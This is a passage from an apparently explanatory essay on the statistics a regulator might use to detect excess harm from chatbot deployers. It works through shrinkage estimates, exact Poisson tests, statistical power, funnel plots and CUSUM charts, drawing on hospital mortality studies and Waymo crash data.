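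The conclusion holds for the star ratings but less well for the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratios. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had a combined O/E ratio of 1.37 and a median of 0.98 under Medicare's method, so the method still hid most of their excess deaths, even though both methods gave similar stars.

The choice of target matters enormously for Deployer A. Suppose that A is a companion app, and that small companion apps have an average true ratio of 2, with a standard deviation of 30% of that average. A's estimate is then

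2 × (11.1 + 5) / (11.1 + 2 × 2) ≈ 2.13

instead of 1.23, and the probability that its true ratio exceeds 1.5 rises from 18% to 89%. A's record is the same in both calculations. In court, A could reasonably object that the higher figure is mostly about other companies.

The right target for shrinkage also depends on the baseline. If the expected counts come from the average of all deployers, it makes sense to shrink toward 1. If they come from people who don't use chatbots, deployers may not average 1. Shrinking toward 1 would then assume that the typical chatbot does no net harm, which may be what the regulator is trying to find out.

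### Missed hospitals and false accusations

Some statisticians prefer not to shrink the estimates, and instead use a fixed-effects model, which estimates each hospital's β from its own patients alone. Medicare's hospital model is a random-effects model, which treats the β's as random draws from a common distribution. Medicare has used fixed effects to compare dialysis centres, which may all have enough events for the method to work.

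Ash and colleagues describe unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch that found fixed-effects models substantially better than random-effects models at detecting outliers. The random-effects models had smaller errors on average but larger ones for exceptional centres. They also adjusted poorly for risk when sicker patients tended to go to better or worse centres. The committee replied that fixed effects give noisier estimates, and that adding hospital features to a random-effects model is a compromise between the two.

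The same trade-off appears with the gamma-Poisson model. If a deployer with 2 expected incidents, like A, has a true ratio of 1, its O/E ratio will typically be off by about 0.7 and its shrunken estimate by about 0.1. If its true ratio is 2.5, the O/E ratio will typically be off by 1.1 and the shrunken estimate by 1.3. For such a deployer, shrinkage gives the smaller typical error when the true ratio is between about 0.45 and 2.2. It gives the larger error outside that range, including for deployers above it, which a regulator most wants to find.

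Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated heart bypass surgery outcomes to see how often each approach misclassifies hospitals. The figures below are for hospitals with 200 cases. A poor hospital is one with twice the average hospital's rate of death or major complications.

| Simulated result at 200 cases | With shrinkage | Without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Poor hospitals missed | 90.6% | 65.3% |
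| Flagged hospitals that were really average | 5.3% | 38.9% |

Both methods miss most of the poor hospitals. For every 100 poor hospitals, the method with shrinkage finds about 9 and wrongly flags fewer than one average hospital, while the method without shrinkage finds about 35 and wrongly flags about 22 average hospitals.

The researchers prefer shrinkage, on the stated assumption that it is worse to accuse an average hospital than to miss a poor one. This is reasonable if a flag leads to a public rating or a fine. If it only leads to an inspector's visit, finding another 25 dangerous hospitals seems worth 22 wasted visits, and a regulator of chatbots might well agree.

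But a regulator doesn't have to give up shrinkage to find them. Among hospitals with the same expected count, shrinkage moves every ratio toward the average by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. The two methods differ mainly in how high a hospital's ratio must be before it is flagged, and a regulator who wants more flags can lower that threshold. Shrinkage changes the ranking only when hospitals differ in size. It is most useful then, because it keeps small hospitals with bad luck from filling the top of the list.

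### Driverless cars in four cities

The most detailed attempt to apply these methods to an AI system is the credibility model for driverless-car liability, from June 2026. It covers 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles in four cities, from June 2025 to April 2026. An insurer could use such a model to decide how far to trust each city's own record. The average is 5.59 crashes per million miles. (These are crashes reported to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. Liability claims are roughly a tenth as common.)

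| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own rate | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights are surprisingly low for so many crashes. Austin had 74 crashes, five standard deviations above the roughly 41 expected at the average rate, so chance alone can't explain the excess. If Poisson variation were the only noise, the weights would be between about 0.91 and 0.98. They are lower because the study estimated the noise from differences between software versions and quarters within each city, and those differences were far larger than the Poisson formula predicts.

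Much of that extra noise may come from errors in the mileage estimates. Waymo doesn't publish miles by software version or by month for each city, so the study divided the total among the cities in proportion to the driverless miles Waymo had driven in each by the end of 2025. This probably underestimates recent miles in a newer city such as Austin, which would make its crash rate look too high. If so, the low weight is a useful precaution, but better mileage data would fix the underlying problem.

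The study also estimates an effect for each software version, which makes sense for any AI product. Shrinkage assumes that a deployer's true ratio stays the same while incidents accumulate, but a software update can change it suddenly. With version effects, an insurer can use an old version's record without assuming that the new version is identical.

However, there is too little data for this. Only three versions appear in the crash reports, and one of them accounts for about 99% of the crashes. According to the fitted model, that version crashes about 14 times as often per mile as one of the others and 16 times as often as the third. Errors in dividing the miles between versions are a more likely explanation than real differences that large.

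The problem also affects the forecasts for new cities. The model predicts 0.98 crashes per million miles in Denver, 1.18 in Boston and 0.68 in Miami, although the lowest rate among the four cities in the data was 2.90. The formula for new cities leaves out the version effect, and the version in nearly all the crash reports multiplies the rate by about six. An insurer that set premiums from these forecasts would probably charge far too little.

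The study also tries a more specific target, as George and colleagues did. It scores how similar cities are in their roads, population and crash history, so that the estimate for Boston draws mostly on data from San Francisco, and the estimate for Denver on data from Austin and Phoenix. The study tested this by removing each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Giving every city the same rate worked very badly, but using the similarity scores did no better than treating the cities as interchangeable.

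The scores could still be useful. In the study's simulations, where similar cities really did have similar crash rates, it took about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of showing that the scores worked better than a simpler measure of similarity. More crashes in the same four cities would not be enough, because each city provides only one example of how cities differ.

### How much do deployers vary?

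The shrunken estimates for A and B assume that true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3. Changing that assumption affects A's result far more than any plausible correction to its records would.

| Assumed standard deviation | Prior strength | Weight on A's own data | Estimate for A | Probability that A's true ratio exceeds 1.5 | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2% | 1.03 | under 0.01% | 1.43 |
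| 0.3 | 11.1 | 15% | 1.23 | 18% | 2.17 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 67% | 2.00 | 70% | 2.46 |

Deployer A's five incidents are almost certainly bad luck if deployers' underlying rates hardly differ, but A is probably dangerous if those rates differ a lot. Medicare can estimate how much hospitals' rates vary because it has data from thousands of them, but a chatbot regulator may have usable data from only five or ten deployers.

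Suppose the regulator knows the true ratios of five deployers exactly, and their standard deviation is 0.3. If true ratios follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation among deployers in general runs from 0.18 to 0.86. A's estimate could then be anywhere from 1.09 to 1.90. With a hundred deployers, the interval would run from 0.26 to 0.35, and A's estimate would be between 1.18 and 1.29. In practice the regulator has only noisy estimates of the ratios, which makes the spread even harder to estimate.

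The driverless-car study had this difficulty with its four cities. Under a standard default assumption about how much cities might differ, its initial forecasts for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude. Even under a later, tighter assumption, the spread between cities remained uncertain. The estimate was 0.38 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so cities might be nearly identical or differ by a factor of two or more.

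Estimating both the average and the spread from the deployers' own data can give odd results when there are few deployers. A regulator with only A and B, which both have a ratio of 2.5, would estimate an average of 2.5 and no spread, and would leave A's ratio at 2.5. The same would happen with ten companies whose ratios were similar because they shared one flawed model.

A regulator could take the spread from a better-studied industry, such as hospitals, but there is little reason to expect chatbot companies to vary as much. A's estimate depends almost entirely on the spread, so it would be more honest to publish it under several assumed spreads, as in the table. B's estimate is above 1.4 in every row, so the regulator can act on B without knowing which spread is right.

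B's record gives some information about the spread of true ratios. If they average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a deployer of B's size has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of 100 or more incidents. At 0.3 the chance is about one in 2,500, and at 1.0 it is about 8%. So even 0.3 may be too small, unless B is a rare exception. Ash and colleagues suggested that Medicare consider distributions with longer tails, which allow for a few extreme hospitals without assuming that all hospitals vary widely. B's estimate would then move closer to 2.5, while the estimates for small deployers would still shrink strongly.

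A's record doesn't help us choose between these three assumptions, because under each one a deployer of A's size has about a 4% chance of having exactly five incidents.

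## How much data it takes to detect excess harm

Deployer A, the smaller of the two invented chatbot companies, had 5 incidents where the baseline predicts 2. Shrinkage can make that look harmless or alarming, depending on how much the regulator thinks deployers vary. A significance test avoids this assumption by calculating only how often a company that exactly matches the baseline would have 5 or more incidents by chance. But with so few incidents, the test will usually fail to detect a company that is twice as dangerous as the baseline.

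### The exact Poisson test

The regulator chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, by convention 5%. The threshold for a flag is then the smallest count that a company with a true ratio of 1 would reach with a probability no higher than that rate. The test is exact because its probabilities come directly from the Poisson formula, and one-sided because only high counts lead to a flag.

If A matches the baseline, it has a 5.3% chance of 5 or more incidents and a 1.7% chance of 6 or more. The threshold is therefore 6, and A's 5 incidents fall just short. If A is twice as dangerous as the baseline, it averages 4 incidents a year and has only a 21% chance of reaching 6, which is the test's power to detect a doubling.

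| Expected incidents | Incidents needed for a flag | Chance of a false flag | Power if the true ratio is 1.5 | Power if it is 2 | Power if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 7% | 14% | 35% |
| 2 (Deployer A) | 6 | 1.7% | 8% | 21% | 55% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 22% | 54% | 93% |
| 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 43% | 84% | over 99% |
| 40 (Deployer B) | 52 | 3.9% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |

Because incidents come in whole numbers, the false-alarm rate is usually well under 5%, and a tiny change in the baseline can move the threshold. If A's expected count were 1.97 instead of 2, its 5 incidents would be significant. Nobody knows a chatbot baseline to within 1.5%, so a regulator shouldn't treat A very differently depending on whether its count reaches the threshold.

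A common target for power is 80%. Reaching it takes about 3 expected incidents if the true ratio is 3, 10 if it is 2, 30 if it is 1.5, 110 if it is 1.25 and 640 if it is 1.1. A expects 2 incidents a year, so detecting a doubling would take five years and detecting a 10% increase would take more than three centuries. A's product would probably change many times in the first five years.

More data on the baseline wouldn't make excess harm at A much easier to detect. Waymo had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles. When it varied the number of human miles in the comparison, the confidence interval hardly changed above 100 million, because almost all the remaining uncertainty came from Waymo's 34 crashes. Similarly, a regulator that studied the baseline risk of every teenager in the country would still be limited by having only 5 incidents at A.

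### When most flags are false

Suppose a regulator tests 100 companies of A's size, of which 5 are twice as dangerous as the baseline and 95 match it. On average, the test flags 1.1 of the dangerous companies and 1.6 of the ordinary ones. About 59% of the flags are false, even though each ordinary company had less than a 2% chance of being flagged.

The share of flags that are false depends on how many companies are dangerous. If 50 of the 100 were twice as dangerous as the rest, the same test would flag about 11 of them and fewer than one ordinary company.

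Lowering the threshold to 5 incidents, so that A gets a flag, makes the share worse. Larger companies allow a much stricter test.

| 100 companies, 5 of them twice as dangerous | Threshold | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 incidents expected at each | 6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 59% |
| 2 incidents expected at each | 5 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 73% |
| 10 incidents expected at each | 16 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 52% |
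| 40 incidents expected at each | 52 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 42% |
| 40 incidents expected at each | 62 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

With 10 expected incidents, the test flags most of the dangerous companies, but half of the companies it flags are still not dangerous. At B's size, the regulator can raise the threshold to 62 incidents, which an ordinary company would reach less than once in a thousand years, and still detect 98% of doublings. An equally strict threshold at A's size would be 9 incidents and would detect 2% of doublings.

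When power is low, even correct flags come with inflated estimates of harm. A company of A's size is flagged only if its observed ratio is at least 3, so a company whose true ratio is 2 is flagged only in an unlucky year. Its observed ratio in those years averages about 3.5, and a regulator who published that figure would overstate the company's excess over the baseline by a factor of 2.5.

### After no incidents at all

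A new deployer may have no incidents to test. The probability of that is e^(−μ), where μ is the true average for the period, and it falls below 5% once μ exceeds about 3. So with 95% confidence,

true rate ≤ 3 / exposure

Under the rule of three, A's true rate could still be as high as 3 per 10,000 user-years even if it had no incidents in its 10,000 user-years. That is 50% above the baseline of 2 per 10,000 for its users. Showing that A's rate was below the baseline would take at least 15,000 user-years without an incident.

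The rule makes some good records look much less impressive. One of the Massachusetts hospitals in the 2002 heart bypass figures had no deaths among 26 patients. The upper bound on its death rate is about 11%, or five times the state average. (The rule gives 11.5%, and the exact calculation for yes-or-no events gives 10.9%.)

### Surgeons who can't be told apart

In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began publishing death rates for individual surgeons. That year, Walker and colleagues used hospital records to estimate how many operations each surgeon performed, and concluded that the published rates could lead to false complacency among surgeons and the public. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) calculated how likely the published rates were to expose a dangerous surgeon, using the death rates and caseloads reported for six kinds of operation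 in the UK between 2010 and 2014.

The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Operation | Surgeons | Death rate | Typical cases per surgeon | Expected deaths | Chance of no deaths at five times the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer surgery | 742 | 3.0% | 55 | 1.65 | under 0.1% |
| Stomach and gullet cancer surgery | 195 | 4.5% | 23 | 1.0 | under 1% |
| Planned aortic aneurysm repair | 417 | 2.2% | 32 | 0.7 | 2% |
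| Hip replacement | 1,625 | 0.4% | 48 | 0.19 | 38% |
| Thyroid removal | 175 | 0.08% | 69 | 0.06 | 76% |
| Weight-loss surgery | 124 | 0.07% | 75 | 0.05 | 77% |

For colon cancer surgery, the typical surgeon's 55 cases gave only about a 20% chance of detecting a death rate three times the average. A surgeon would need more than 200 cases for a 90% chance. For hip replacement, the chance of detecting even a rate five times the average was below 20%. Harrison and colleagues doubt that thyroid and weight-loss surgeons perform enough operations in a career to give a good chance of detecting a high death rate.

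All but one of these roughly 3,300 surgeons had been rated acceptable in the published results. Harrison and colleagues conclude that a death rate within the expected range isn't reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

The low power for colon surgery seems to come partly from the control limit. A power of 20% implies that a surgeon needed about seven deaths in 55 operations to cross it. An exact one-sided test at the 5% level would flag a surgeon at five deaths and detect about 56% of surgeons with triple the average death rate. No test could detect most thyroid surgeons with five times the average death rate, because three out of four of them would have no deaths.

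The frequency of the outcome matters as much as the number of operations. Gurusamy, Toon and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*, combined 30 studies covering 10,712 patients. About 3.1% died soon after the operation, and 47% had complications. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a surgeon who performed 50 pancreatic resections a year would stand out on deaths only if their rate were more than five times the average, but would stand out on complications at 1.4 times the average. However, complications are harder to define. The studies reported rates between 3.3% and 100%, partly because they classified complications differently.

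Harrison and colleagues recommend judging rare deaths mainly by hospital instead of by surgeon. This gives more data, but often still not much. Lipitz‐Snyderman, Lavery and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults*, examined 340,489 Medicare cancer operations at 3,860 American hospitals over three years. The median hospital performed 34 operations over the three years, which gives 0.8 expected deaths at the overall death rate of 2.4%.

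For most single cancers the numbers were far smaller. The median hospital that operated on lung cancer had 9 such patients, or about 0.4 expected deaths. It would need roughly 200 to reach the 10 expected deaths that give good power to detect a doubling. For breast cancer, with a death rate of 0.2%, it would need about 5,000, and the median was 17. (Hospitals also treat younger and privately insured patients, so their full caseloads were larger.)

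Yet Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues found clear evidence that hospitals differed. A patient's odds of dying were 44% higher at a hospital one standard deviation worse than average than at a hospital one standard deviation better than average. They estimated that raising the worst quarter of hospitals to the median could prevent about 500 deaths a year. They could detect these differences because their data included about 8,000 deaths across all the hospitals. You would need around 165 expected deaths, or nearly 7,000 operations, at a single hospital to show that it was one standard deviation worse than average, with about 20% higher odds of death.

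A chatbot regulator could end up in the same position. At the baseline rate, ten companies of A's size would have 20 expected incidents between them. If all ten were twice as dangerous as the baseline, a test of their combined count would detect it 97% of the time. A high combined count might justify a rule for the whole group, but the regulator still wouldn't know whether every company was dangerous or only a few, and would have little evidence against any one of them.

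### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

The best-known calculation of this kind for an AI system is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. *Driving to Safety* estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they killed fewer people per mile than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 3 / 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death. Google's driverless fleet had 55 cars at the time of the report and had covered about 1.3 million miles.

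That was the easiest case, because it assumed perfect driving. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for that many deaths to occur. Showing with 80% power that a fleet's death rate was 20% lower than the human rate would take about 11 billion miles, and showing that it was 5% lower would take 215 billion.

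Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to reach the first target and about 500 years to reach the 11 billion miles. They concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

The required mileage is now more attainable. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's first target. It was adding about 17 million miles a month, enough to drive as far in six weeks as RAND's hypothetical fleet would have driven in a year.

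Waymo's record includes at least two fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo in 2025*, a web page that tracks the company's incidents for lawyers and others, dates the first to January 2025. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes the second, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot, was thrown into the path of another car and died in hospital. At RAND's human rate, about 3 deaths would be expected over 271 million miles. If these two are the only ones, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate.

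It is still unclear whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but Waymo's large advantage on serious injuries is already clear, because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. Understanding AI found 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and the only death it describes among them is the motorcyclist's. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, treated the whole question as open.

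The 11 billion miles can also make the task look too hard, because the required mileage falls quickly as the improvement grows. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% below RAND's human rate would have an 87% chance of recording significantly fewer deaths over about 580 million miles. The human rate would predict 6.3 deaths over that distance, and two or fewer would be significantly low. At its recent pace, Waymo would pass 580 million miles around the end of 2027. But it has already had two deaths, so it would have to get there without a third, and a fleet that safe would still have only about a 50% chance of doing so.

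RAND's benchmark is crude for this purpose. It covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles. It also divides deaths by the miles of all the vehicles involved, while Waymo's count includes any death in a crash involving one of its cars. This mismatch probably makes the comparison too harsh on Waymo.

### When the baseline is the larger error

With enough incidents, chance barely limits how small an excess the regulator can detect. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, slightly fewer than the 900 million a week OpenAI has reported for ChatGPT. If 9 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without the chatbot, the expected number of deaths is 72,000, with a standard deviation of about 270. If chance were the only source of error, the regulator could detect an excess of less than 1%.

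However, a 1% error in the baseline is an error of 720 deaths. If the true figure without the chatbot were 72,720, a harmless chatbot would fail the test about 85% of the time. If the baseline were 1% too high, a chatbot that caused 720 deaths a year would appear to cause none.

Nobody could know this baseline to within 1%. The users may be younger, lonelier or richer than the general population, and suicide rates vary with all of these. Even the rates for human driving, which are much better documented, aren't known that precisely. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that counting unreported injuries would raise the US injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. The death rate also fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a benchmark can go out of date while a company is still driving the miles it needs for the comparison.

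The two kinds of error combine roughly as

relative error = √(1/E + b²)

where E is the expected count and b is the relative uncertainty in the baseline. Chance contributes 1/E, which shrinks as data accumulate, but b stays the same.

| Expected incidents | Error from chance alone | With a baseline uncertain by 1% | With a baseline uncertain by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Deployer A) | 71% | 71% | 71% |
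| 40 (Deployer B) | 16% | 16% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 10.5% |
| 72,000 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 10% |

The counting error and the baseline error are equal when E = 1/b². If the baseline is uncertain by 10%, this happens at 100 expected incidents. Beyond that, the regulator would do better to spend money on improving the baseline than to wait for more incidents. The regulator therefore needs a better comparison group to assess the giant chatbot, but still needs more data to assess A.

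B falls between these two cases. Its 100 incidents would stop being significant only if the correct expected count were about 84, more than twice the assumed 40. A baseline could be that wrong, but an error that large would need an explanation. A 1% error in the giant chatbot's baseline would be unsurprising, so a regulator would have to ignore any small excess there, even one that represented hundreds of deaths a year.

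### What a regulator can conclude from a non-significant result

A non-significant result means chance could plausibly explain the count. The upper confidence limit shows how much harm the result rules out, so a regulator should publish that limit with the result. Suppose A had 2 incidents next year and B had 45. Neither count would be significant, and both ratios would look reassuring, at 1.0 and 1.1. But the 95% upper limit for the true ratio would be 3.1 for A and 1.4 for B. The regulator could therefore say that B, but not A, was very unlikely to be twice as dangerous as the baseline.

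The ratio for B still allows about 18 excess incidents a year, compared with about 4 for A. A regulator concerned with total harm might therefore want a tighter limit for B than for A.

Small samples can also make a deployer look more harmful than it is. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', but Waymo had driven relatively few miles there. Neither a high nor a low rate from such a small sample would show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers.

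A regulator can avoid choosing its interpretation after the fact by calculating the test's power before looking at the incidents. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods first and evaluates an outcome only when a power analysis suggests that it has enough miles. Before testing A, the regulator would have to announce that the test would miss a doubling of harm four times out of five. It might then decide not to run the test, or at least not to let A advertise that it had passed.

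A regulator could also reverse the burden of proof by using a non-inferiority test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. The company must then show that it is no more than some agreed amount worse than the baseline. If the limit is twice the baseline rate, a company that exactly matches the baseline needs about 10 expected incidents for a roughly 80% chance of passing. If the limit is 1.5 times the baseline rate, it needs about 33, which would take A more than sixteen years.

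If a company of A's size, with 2 expected incidents, matches the baseline, it has only about a 14% chance of proving that it is less than twice as dangerous. If it is twice as dangerous, a regulator has only a 21% chance of detecting that. Whether companies this small can continue therefore depends largely on which test the regulator uses. Most of them, including most of the dangerous ones, can continue if the regulator has to prove harm. Requiring companies to prove safety would shut out most of them, including most of the careful ones.

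## Setting alarm thresholds and monitoring over time

The exact Poisson test is used to assess one company from a single incident count. A regulator usually has to monitor many companies for years and decide in advance how bad a record must look before anyone acts on it.

### The funnel plot

A funnel plot shows each company as a point, with its expected count along the bottom and its O/E ratio up the side. A horizontal line marks the target, which is 1 if companies ought to match the baseline. The curves above and below the line are control limits, and a company that matches the baseline will rarely fall outside them. The standard deviation of such a company's ratio is 1/√E, where E is its expected count, so the limits lie at roughly 1 ± 2/√E and 1 ± 3/√E. The limits are wide on the left, where the companies are small, and narrow toward the right.

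About 95% of companies that match the baseline fall within the inner limits, and 99.8% within the outer ones. When counts are small, limits calculated from the Poisson distribution are more accurate.

| Expected incidents | Inner limits (95%) | Outer limits (99.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Deployer A) | 0 to 2.6 | 0 to 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.43 to 1.67 | 0.17 to 2.1 |
| 40 (Deployer B) | 0.70 to 1.32 | 0.55 to 1.52 |
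| 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

The hypothetical Deployers A and B are both plotted at a height of 2.5. A is just inside its inner limit, but B is far above its outer limit.

HQIP's guidance for comparing English healthcare providers, *Detection and Management of Outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), calls a result beyond two standard deviations an "alert" and one beyond three an "alarm". Many alerts are false. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2012), Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues plotted the change in bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts fell outside the inner limits, compared with about eight expected by chance alone.

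### When companies vary more than chance allows

Sometimes far too many points fall outside the limits for chance and a few bad providers to explain. Statisticians call this overdispersion. In 2012, 34 trusts were above the plain Poisson limit on England's national mortality index, according to Significance's *Stafford Hospital*, an article in a statistics magazine. With limits widened for overdispersion, only 10 were. (England still publishes the index. The latest *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers the year to March 2026.)

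The extra spread may come from poor risk adjustment or from real differences in care. Incidents can also cluster. In the published discussion of Spiegelhalter and colleagues' paper, Woody Caan, a former health service manager, described the "nightmare shift", in which one violent episode on a ward set off several more.

The simplest correction widens all the limits by the same factor. For each company, the analyst calculates z, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts. If chance were the only source of variation, z² would average about 1. If z² averages 4, the limits should be twice as wide (√4 = 2).

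An additive correction assumes instead that the companies' true ratios vary, with a standard deviation of τ. The standard deviation of an observed ratio is then

√(1/E + τ²)

With τ = 0.3, B's outer limit rises from about 1.5 to 2.0, and B is still outside it. But for a company with 1,000 expected incidents, the outer limit rises from 1.1 to 1.9, so it could have 800 excess incidents a year without triggering an alarm. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive version because real funnels often stop narrowing for large hospitals. They also pull the most extreme z-values inward before estimating the spread, so that the worst hospitals don't widen the limits used to detect them.

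The choice of correction can change whether a hospital trust falls outside the outer limit. In late 2006, Mid Staffordshire was outside that limit for emergency admissions under the additive correction but inside it under the multiplicative one. Investigators later found sustained excess mortality at the trust.

Without correction, large providers are flagged at a higher rate than small ones. Xia, He and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for total variation and robustness in profiling health care providers*, tested 6,363 American dialysis centres at the 5% level. The uncorrected test flagged 12.1% of them, including 14.0% of the largest third and 10.9% of the smallest. Limits fitted to the actual spread flagged about 6%, with little difference by size.

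Wider limits can also hide harm that many deployers cause. Suppose five of ten companies of B's size have 40 incidents each and the other five have 100. The average is 70, so the harmful five have ratios of 1.43, just outside the ordinary outer limit of 1.39. However, the spread between the companies gives a τ of about 0.44, which raises even the inner limit to 1.9. The regulator flags nobody, although five companies have 60 excess incidents each. Using people without chatbots as the target doesn't solve this, because limits fitted to the spread would widen around that target too.

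Xia and colleagues show how to hold providers responsible for any chosen share of the spread, but the share they should answer for can't be estimated from the data. For chatbots, I would start with the plain limits and make companies argue for wider ones, because nobody yet knows how much variation is acceptable.

### Why monthly tests always raise an alarm in the end

Suppose a regulator tests each company's monthly count at the 5% level. A company that matches the baseline has a 95% chance of passing each month, so its chance of passing every month is 0.95¹² = 54% over a year and under 5% over five years. With 100 such companies, the regulator can expect five false alarms a month, or fewer if the companies are as small as A.

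Testing the running total each month is less likely to cause a false alarm than testing each month's count separately, but the risk still grows with every test. When the count is large, ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and the chance approaches 100% if the testing never stops.

England's healthcare regulator had an extreme version of this problem, with about 1,200 patient groups at 160 trusts, so potentially 200,000 charts. It aimed to keep false alarms below 10% of all alarms. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that this generally meant raising an alarm only for a result that chance would produce about once in a thousand times.

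### Sequential tests and CUSUM charts

The sequential probability ratio test is designed for repeated looks at accumulating data. It compares how well two hypotheses explain a company's record, for example that its rate equals the baseline and that its rate is double the baseline. By the Poisson formula, O incidents are 2^O × e^(−E) times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. The logarithm of that number is the score:

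score = O × ln 2 − E

Each incident therefore adds 0.693 to the score, and each expected incident subtracts 1. A's score for the year is 5 × 0.693 − 2 = 1.47, so its record is about 4.3 times as probable if its rate has doubled as it is if its rate is unchanged. B's score is 29.3.

The regulator raises an alarm if the score rises to ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the company if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β is the accepted chance of missing a doubling. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the boundaries are 2.77 and −1.56. A's score is between them, so the regulator keeps monitoring. At B's current rate, its score would cross the upper boundary in about five weeks. The error rates hold approximately no matter how often the regulator checks the score.

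A test that ends by clearing a company doesn't suit a product that may change next month. Continuing to add up the score is no better, because a good record lowers the score and delays detection of a later increase in the rate. If B matched the baseline for three years, its score would fall to about −37. If its rate then doubled, the score would take more than two years just to return to zero.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never going below zero:

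new value = max(0, old value + 0.693 × new incidents − new expected incidents)

The timing of incidents now matters. A's chart ends the year at about 1.7 if its five incidents are evenly spaced, but at 3.3 or higher if all five happen in December.

The regulator raises an alarm when the chart reaches a chosen level. A higher level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting real harm. The averages below are calculated from the Poisson model, with the chart starting at zero.

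| Alarm level | Time between false alarms, A | Time between false alarms, B | Delay in detecting a doubling, A | Delay in detecting a doubling, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 years | 1.7 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 100 years | 5 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 months |
| 5 | 290 years | 15 years | 5.5 years | 3.3 months |
| 7 | 2,200 years | 110 years | 8.1 years | 4.8 months |

Each increase of 1 in the level roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds a fixed delay, the time in which a company would expect 2.6 incidents. Strict levels therefore add little delay for B. For A, a regulator might prefer a level of 2, which would detect a doubling in a little under two years, with a false alarm about every ten years. But monitoring 100 companies like A at that level would produce about ten false alarms a year.

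A CUSUM also depends heavily on the baseline. The chart rises on average whenever the true incident rate is more than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the assumed baseline. If the real baseline is 50% higher than the regulator believes, the chart for a company that causes no excess harm will therefore climb until it triggers an alarm.

In hospitals, patients' risks differ too much for a single baseline rate. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, scored each patient according to predicted risk. To detect a doubling of the odds of death, their chart adds ln(2/(1 + p)) when a patient with predicted risk p dies and subtracts ln(1 + p) when the patient survives. A death adds 0.67 if the patient's risk was 2.5%, but only 0.26 if it was 54%. When p is tiny, as it is for chatbot users, these scores are almost exactly ln 2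 for a death and −p for a survival, which gives the simpler rule for A and B.

They tried the chart on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre. Without risk adjustment, it signalled that trainee surgeons were unusually good and an experienced surgeon unusually bad. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had the easier cases. With an alarm level of 4.5, the adjusted chart would raise a false alarm about once every nine years. It would detect a doubling in the odds of death after an average of 215 patients, which would take two to three months. An otherwise similar chart that added up observed minus expected deaths needed 485 patients.

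Steiner and colleagues ran a second chart to detect a halving of the odds. If a surgeon improves and nobody lowers the baseline, the first chart becomes slow to detect a later decline.

### Bristol and Shipman

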